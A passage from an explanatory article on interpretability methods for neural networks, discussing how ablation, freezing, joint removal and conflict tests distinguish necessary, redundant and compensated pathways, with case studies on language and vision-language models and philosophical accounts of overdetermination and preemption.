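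The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. For four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared each head's score with the loss from freezing that head on separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the score. In every model, this did more damage than removing the main heads with ten random ones. But the best gradient method, which used only the intact model, did about as well on average. Many of the extra induction heads may therefore have been active all along, rather than only after the main heads were removed.

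The score is best used to make a shortlist. Freezing and joint ablation then have to show what the shortlisted components do.

### The procedure for two pathways

In the French example, a researcher who wants to know whether something compensates for the copying pathway can proceed as follows:

1. **Measure the direct effect.** On the agreeing prompts, calculate what the copying heads at the final position add to the margin of Paris over Rome.
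2. **Ablate the pathway.** Insert the neutral value, let everything else respond, and record the new margin. Subtract the change in direct effect from the change in the margin to get the self-repair.
3. **Find what grew.** Compare the direct contribution of every later head and MLP before and after the ablation. Use conditional co-ablation as well if a component might act through others. Keep the prompts for this search separate from those for the remaining steps.
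4. **Freeze it.** Repeat the ablation with the components that grew held at their intact outputs for the same prompt. Do the same with random components from the same layers.
5. **Freeze the normalisation.** Record the scaling factors in the intact run and reuse them after the ablation. This shows how much of the remaining margin comes from rescaling.
6. **Ablate the pathway and its backups together.** Use a neutral value for both, and compare the joint drop with the separate ones.

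The researcher then repeats the steps for recall, because compensation may work in only one direction. At each step, the researcher needs results for individual prompts as well as averages, because self-repair varies so much.

Step 5 needs its own check, which is to replay the recorded scaling factors in an otherwise intact run. Gong and colleagues did this first and confirmed that the logits changed by less than 0.001. When they then froze the scaling during the ablations, the backups kept about 81% of their growth, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore added noise to the search more than it produced the backups.

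A component whose contribution grows after an ablation may belong to either pathway. The name movers and their backups all copy "Mary" from the prompt, so they form a single pathway, and removing only the name movers ablates it incompletely. The same could happen with copying in the French example. If the ablated model can still answer "The capital of Tavoria is Paris. The capital of Tavoria is", the backup is another copying component, and the researcher should add it to the copying pathway. If the model can no longer copy on that prompt, and the components whose contributions grew are ones that recall "Paris" on the weights-only prompt, recall is compensating for copying.

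In the four runs, a backup inside the copying pathway makes copying look less important than it is. If the recall pathway responds to the ablation, the runs overestimate how much recall contributed in the intact network, as in the toy example where B's contribution rose from 2 to 4.

### What freezing can get wrong

A frozen component's output still includes whatever it read from the pathway before the ablation. Suppose that copying adds 4 to the margin directly and another 1 through a recall head that reads the copied "Paris" from the stream and reinforces it. Ablating copying should lower the margin by 5. If the researcher freezes the recall head, its output still includes the reinforcement, and the margin falls by only 4. This could happen on agreeing prompts, where the vector for the second "France" may already contain information from the statement.

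Freezing can also exaggerate a loss. In the anti-erasure example, an early component added 1 to the margin and a later MLP subtracted 0.7. With the early component ablated and the MLP frozen, the margin is −0.7, because the MLP still cancels a contribution that no longer exists. This may explain some of the large losses in Gong and colleagues' tests. Their selections of the eight heads whose direct contributions grew most repeatedly included the copy-suppressing head, and freezing the selected heads produced a loss of 1.62. So a researcher should check whether a component was adding to the margin or subtracting from it before calling it a backup.

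Freezing more components doesn't solve the problem. Freezing everything after the ablated pathway measures only the direct effect and leaves out any legitimate contribution through later layers. Under the joint rule, freezing the MLP would keep the margin at 4 after A's removal and hide that A is necessary. It is better to freeze only the components that grew and to report which ones.

Freezing components may also create a state that no input would produce, because the ablated pathway is in one condition while the frozen components behave as though it were in another. Rushing and Nanda raise a similar concern about ablation itself, since training never prepared the model for such combinations. They found that rescaling, one form of self-repair, is a side effect of how the network normalises its activations, though they had initially thought the model learned to repair itself. Other forms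 may be side effects too. They suggest freezing the normalisation, changing only selected connections instead of a component's whole output, or avoiding zero ablation.

The weights-only prompt can help show whether the recall components' response to ablation is an artefact. "Many people in France like music. The capital of France is" contains no capital to copy, so the copying pathway is uninformative without any intervention. If the recall components contribute about as much on this prompt as on the agreeing prompt after ablation, their response resembles ordinary model behaviour. If they contribute more only after ablation, the increase may be an artefact. The comparison isn't exact because the prompts differ in wording, so it would need to be repeated with several replacement sentences.

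Comparing the agreeing prompt with the weights-only one could also reveal a simpler cause of compensation. Paraselli and colleagues found that attention to a false statement weakened recall. If attention to a true statement also weakens recall, recall would be weaker on the agreeing prompt than on the weights-only one, and removing the copying pathway might strengthen it. The recall pathway would then contribute more after the ablation, even without any dedicated backup components.

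### What is contributed now and what would be lost

Direct and total effect measure different things, and neither is a corrected version of the other. In GPT-2 small, the three name mover heads contribute 2.52 to the margin (direct effect), but removing them would lower it by 0.28 (total effect).

The total effect is the right measure for deciding whether a pathway is necessary or redundant, because those terms describe what happens when only that pathway is missing and the rest of the network can respond. An engineer who wants to delete a component also needs the total effect. It includes self-repair, so freezing the rest of the network to prevent self-repair would give a misleading prediction of what the deletion will do.

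Explaining how the intact network produced a particular answer requires measuring a component's direct effect and any influence it has through later components. Ablating the component while the rest of the network is free to respond can miss most of this, and McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation. A researcher who ranks components by total effect alone could put the name movers near the bottom, even though they were mostly responsible for the answer.

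On agreeing inputs, the result with the responding components frozen helps describe the kind of redundancy. If the margin after ablating copying stays high with those components frozen, recall was already strong enough on its own. If it stays high only when they are free to respond, the answer survives because they change their behavior, and the claim of redundancy should include that dependence. The claim is then less certain to hold on other prompts, where the same components may respond differently. It also leaves open whether a pathway that contributed to the answer but wasn't needed for it still counts as a cause.

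## What the combined results allow you to conclude

Together, the conflict test, the removals and the frozen run rule out many of the explanations that each leaves open alone. In the table, a pathway "steers" if changing it shifts the answer when the sources disagree. The next three columns describe the margin on agreeing inputs.

| Conflict test | Pathway removed alone | Both pathways removed | Removed alone, backups frozen | Verdict |
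|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop | Necessary on these inputs |
| Steers | Partial drop | Sum of the single drops | Partial drop | Contributor |
| Steers | No drop | Large drop | No drop | Redundant with the other pathway |
| Steers | No drop | Large drop | Drop | In use but compensated |
| Steers | No drop | No drop | Varies | A third route carries the answer |
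| Does not steer | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop | Needed for something other than choosing the answer |

A drop is large if the margin falls to about zero or below, so that the model no longer gives the answer, and partial if the margin shrinks but the model still gives the answer. To report no drop, a researcher needs an estimate precise enough to rule out a drop that would matter, not just a statistically nonsignificant result.

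The toy rules illustrate most verdicts. Pathway A is necessary under the joint rule, a contributor under the additive rule, redundant under the saturating rule, and compensated under the backup rule. An early MLP that processes the word "France" might be needed even though it doesn't steer the answer. Recall and copying may both rely on it, but its output is nearly the same whether the prompt states Paris or Rome, so patching it between those prompts changes little. If a pathway doesn't steer the answer and ablating it causes no drop, there is no evidence that it takes part.

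A large joint drop does not by itself show that two pathways are redundant. Suppose that the margin is $4b$ unless A opposes B, in which case it is 0. This network gives the same margins as the additive, saturating and joint networks on every intact input, so A steers. On an agreeing input, removing A alone leaves the margin unchanged, while removing B alone lowers it by 4, as does removing both. A is not a substitute for B in this network because it can block an answer but cannot produce one. A counts as a substitute only if the joint drop is clearly larger than the drop from removing B alone, which here means a positive interaction.

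More than one verdict can also apply to the same pathway. In GPT-2 small, other heads compensated for most of the name movers' contribution, and about half of the margin remained even when the researchers removed the name movers and their known backups together. These results reflect both compensation and a third route, so the fractions of the margin are more informative than the verdict alone.

### Vision as the default, memory as an override

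In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models of 3 to 10 billion parameters on pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture was or what colour strawberries usually are. They kept only pictures for which the intact model answered both questions as intended, leaving 73 to 212 of the 467, depending on the model.

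They then patched each attention head's output at the final position from one question into the other while keeping the picture the same. In each model, 8 to 24 heads stood out for moving the answer towards the one the other question had produced. The researchers set the outputs of all these heads to zero and counted how often the answer switched to the competing colour:

| Model | Heads removed | Usual-colour answers flipped | Visible-colour answers flipped |
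|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models answer from the picture by default and that answers from memory depend on "causally necessary" heads. In every model, removing these heads changed answers from memory far more than answers from the picture. General damage does not easily explain this difference, since the models could still name the visible colour. The pattern held on a second set of odd pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, where removing the heads flipped 38 to 59% of memory-based answers and 4 to 14% of visual ones.

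However, all of these ablations used inputs on which the picture and the model's memory disagreed. The study included pictures with the normal colours, but used them to measure the intact models' accuracy and to search for heads by patching. It reports no ablations on them. The intact models named the usual colour correctly for 92 to 96% of the normal pictures and 18 to 56% of the recoloured ones. The high accuracy on normal pictures is weak evidence that the models used memory, because a model that reported only the visible colour would also get a red strawberry right.

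In the table of verdicts, this evidence fills only the first column. It shows that the heads steer, which excludes the verdict that they are needed only for something other than choosing the answer. It can't distinguish between the other five verdicts, because they depend on what happens when the heads are removed on agreeing inputs. The heads are necessary for answering questions about the usual colour of a recoloured object. If vision is the default, they are probably not necessary for the same question about a red strawberry, since the model could still get "red" from the picture without them. In Hu's Stroop experiment, ablation caused many errors when the ink and the word differed but few when they matched, which is a reason not to assume that the result for recoloured objects carries over to normally coloured ones.

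The evidence for vision as the default is also indirect. Visual answers survived the removal of heads that support memory, which shows that vision doesn't need those heads. To test the visual pathway itself, the researchers searched for heads again, this time changing the picture and keeping the question the same. Removing the heads they found flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of visual answers. In the two PaliGemma models, it flipped more memory-based answers (35.7% and 25.7%) than visual ones (17.4% and 1.8%), so the heads found in those models are not specific to vision. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that intervening only at the final position may underestimate components that act earlier. A low flip rate could mean that vision has many redundant routes, or that the search missed most of the visual pathway.

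Flip rates also don't clearly distinguish heads that contribute separately from heads that are redundant. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when the whole group was removed did not flip when any single head was removed. The paper treats this as redundancy, but 21 heads that each add a little to the margin would produce the same result. Removing a single head lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 in cases where the answer didn't flip, which fits separate contributions at least as well as redundancy. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, removing one head flipped 58.7% of the answers.

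Lietzow and colleagues suggest crossing both questions with both versions of each picture as a next step. Adding ablations to that design would provide the missing evidence. A researcher would ask for the usual colour of the red strawberry and measure the margin of red over blue with the network intact, without the memory heads, without the visual pathway, and without both. A grey drawing of a strawberry would show whether the model can recall the colour without seeing it in the picture.

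### A network with a second route built in

In most models, nobody knows in advance how many routes lead to an answer, so it is hard to check conclusions drawn from ablation. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) trained small language models whose routes they could list. One module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is. The network has to combine the two to answer "Where is the football?" The modules communicate through a shared message called the workspace, an idea from a theory of consciousness.

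In their "bypass" experiment, they added a direct link between the two reading modules. During training, they set the workspace to zero on half of the examples so that the network had to learn to manage without it. The link and the workspace carry information from the same records, so they support the same answer on ordinary inputs.

The researchers then removed the workspace, the link or both in two such models. They replaced the messages either with zeros or with messages from another input. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 512:

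| Removed | Model A, zeros | Model A, other messages | Model B, zeros | Model B, other messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 364 | 364 | 363 | 363 |
| Workspace | 342 | 268 | 357 | 279 |
| Direct link | 363 | 240 | 366 | 304 |
| Both | 120 | 109 | 147 | 124 |

In one analysis, He and Wu treated the models as if they didn't know about the link. Setting the workspace to zero reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 in one model and 6 in the other, so an analyst who didn't know about the link would conclude that the network barely needs the workspace. The network may still use it, however, because removing both channels reduced the number of correct answers by 244 and 216, leaving accuracy close to that of guessing among four options.

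The conflict test had already suggested that the workspace plays a role in the answer. Suppose one input has Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital, and a second input has Bill in the kitchen with the football. He and Wu transplanted the workspace message about who has the football from the second input into the first. A network that does not use the message should output "room", and one that copies the second input's answer should output "kitchen". A network that combines the new holder with its own record of where people are should output "hospital". The transplant changed 76 outputs in one model and 134 in the other to this combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size.

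The workspace therefore steers the output, and removing it causes little loss on its own but a large loss when the link is removed too. This means the workspace is either redundant or compensated for. To decide which, a researcher would remove the workspace while holding the link's messages at the values they have in the intact network.

The choice of replacement matters here too. With zeros, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses by 221 and 213 answers. With messages from other inputs, the excess is only 35 and 96, and the first model looks almost additive. These networks learned during training to work with an empty workspace, whereas a message from another input supports a wrong answer. Zero is therefore a reasonable neutral value for the workspace, although it often isn't in ordinary models. It would still be worth measuring the margin, since these losses are counts of correct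 answers.

Building a route into a network doesn't guarantee that the trained network will use it. In another version, He and Wu started the link at zero and didn't remove the workspace during training. The link stayed almost unused, and no measure of its use exceeded 5 cases in 512. They could treat the bypass models as having two working routes only because transplants through either channel changed many answers.

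They also trained a model in which one module could read all the records. Neither setting its shared message to zero nor transplanting a message from another input changed any of 2,048 outputs. An analyst who measured only how much performance drops when the workspace is removed could easily confuse this model with the bypass models. The transplant shows that the message affects the outputs of the bypass models but not of this one.

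Joint removal works only if the analyst knows what else to remove. If the analyst had paired the workspace with some irrelevant component, the answer would have survived the joint removal. The analyst would then have correctly concluded that a third route carries the answer, and would have had reason to search further. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to search. After removing the subnetwork identified for a task, the researchers ran the same discovery method on what remained and found almost no working replacement in any of four models. They caution that this doesn't exclude redundancy spread over a much larger set of connections, or a backup that only a different objective or dataset would reveal.

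### Causes that are not necessary

A pathway can produce an answer that doesn't depend on it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes two people who each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Both caused his death, although he would have died if only one of them had poisoned him. If each had given half a lethal dose, both doses would have been necessary and neither would have been sufficient.

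Ablation relies on the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains two ways this can fail. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same time and either alone would have broken it, this is *overdetermination*. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, this is *preemption*, because her throw prevented his from having any effect. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy, yet it would be strange to say that her rock didn't break it.

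The verdicts correspond to different versions of this story:

| Verdict | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Only Suzy throws a rock |
| Contributor | Each rock adds to the damage |
| Redundant | Both rocks hit at once (overdetermination) |
| In use but compensated | Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have hit otherwise (preemption) |
| A third route carries the answer | Someone else's rock breaks the bottle even if neither of them throws |
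| Needed for something else | The bottle has to be standing within reach |

The redundant pathway could also be a backup. Suppose that A does nothing while B is working and takes over when B fails. Removing A alone then leaves the answer intact, even with later components frozen, and removing both destroys it. Overdetermination would give the same results, so the researcher also has to remove B while freezing A. If that destroys the answer, B was producing it and A was only a backup. If the answer survives the removal of either pathway alone under freezing, each was already supplying enough to produce it.

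Mueller gives backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of preemption in language models. He also says that ordinary ablation would reveal the component that acts first, but this is true only if the backup compensates only partly. If the backup compensates fully, removing the first component leaves the output unchanged.

Freezing solves this problem, and philosophers have a close equivalent. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows a test of whether something was a cause to hold other variables at their actual values. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) works through the case of the rocks. Billy's rock hits the bottle only if he throws it and Suzy's hasn't already hit. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would hit, so the bottle would still break. But Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw,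 the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause.

The frozen run does the same with a network. It can still fail to identify a pathway as a cause if the outcome is too coarse. Under the backup rule, removing A with the backup frozen lowers the margin from 4 to 2, but the answer stays right because B still contributes. A is therefore a cause of the margin being 4 but not, by itself, of the answer being right. Freezing doesn't help with overdetermination. Halpern treats the two throws together as the cause in that case, with each throw as a part of it, which corresponds to removing both pathways.

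Dyrkolbotn argues that such definitions can still exclude real contributions. Suppose that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's definition, Jane's dose is part of the cause if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. It seems wrong for this to depend on what Julie might have done. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count anything that contributed to the outcome as a cause. For neural networks, this is a good reason to report the margin and direct effects as well as whether ablation changed the answer.

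It is unclear how common true overdetermination is in large language models. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated it there, and that the effects of components that do the same thing usually add up. Niwa and colleagues' routes from a year to a fact are consistent with this, since they are nearly additive. He and Wu's bypass models do show redundancy between routes, but they are tiny and their training encouraged it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing single units hardly changed a language model's predictions, while removing a block of them did more damage than the single effects would suggest. The paper attributes this to training, which it says spreads each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

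In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) changed the answers of three small models by patching groups of 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question. For example, activations from a question about the main character of *The Lion King* changed "Scar" to "Simba". The study then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For some of the questions whose answer the whole group could change, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. These results show that there are several ways to steer the models towards the wrong answer, but they don't show overdetermination, where several groups independently support the right one.

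### Necessary components that do not carry the computation

A large drop can lead to the opposite mistake. If the network fails without a component, it is tempting to conclude that the component performs the computation in question, or tells the rest of the network which computation to perform. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He asked four things about selected attention heads:

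- Does removing them damage the answer?
- Can a simple classifier read the type of task from their activations?
- Does putting back their original activations repair the damage on the same prompt?
- Does moving their activations to another prompt also move the requested computation?

In Qwen2.5-7B, a head that matters for time arithmetic carried some information about the prompt, but there was no sign that it carried the instruction to add. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer on time arithmetic by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. For the most important of these heads, restoring its activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied its activations from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction, which raised the score of the addition answer by 1.209. But activations from a control prompt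 that also asked for subtraction raised that score more, by 1.338.

The main comparison included eight heads or groups of heads whose original activations on the prompt repaired most of the damage. None transferred the computation cleanly to the other prompt. Some had almost no effect, some moved the score in the wrong direction, and others did no better than the controls.

These failures don't prove that the heads lack a transferable instruction. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In a check of the method, a known task representation raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, which is closer to the main experiment. In a small purpose-built network, the method could override an explicit request in the prompt, but only one of three training runs had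 produced a suitable representation. The heads may therefore be needed for something other than choosing the computation, or the method may be unable to detect what they carry.

The way a researcher removes a component can also create this kind of result. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that later components depended on. Replacing the activations with a mean would have avoided the large drop, and the test would not have indicated that these neurons are needed.

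The conflict test needs controls as well. In the *Lion King* experiment, patching in activations from an unrelated riddle also reduced the margin, typically by 85 to 92%. Part of the original effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer, not from evidence for "Simba". A researcher can conclude that a pathway steers towards an answer only if activations from a prompt that supports that answer shift the output towards it more than activations from other prompts do.

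A necessary pathway that steers the answer can still play different roles in different networks. He and Wu trained two more models with the same design, changing only the training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed without the workspace. An ordinary patch changed every answer to the donor's in both models, but the transplant with three possible answers distinguished them. One model gave the donor's own answer in 511 of 512 cases, so the sending module had worked out the answer and the receiving module had passed it on. The other gave the combined answer in all 512, so the receiving module had looked up the answer itself, using the message.

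A similar test could show what the copying heads carry in the example about capitals. The prompt could be "The capital of Tavoria is Paris. The capital of Belvania is Rome. The capital of Tavoria is", with both countries invented. The donor prompt would have the same layout but give the capitals as Madrid and Oslo and end by asking about Belvania. If patching the heads from the donor changes the answer to "Oslo", they carry the city itself. If it changes the answer to "Rome", they carry information about which statement to read.
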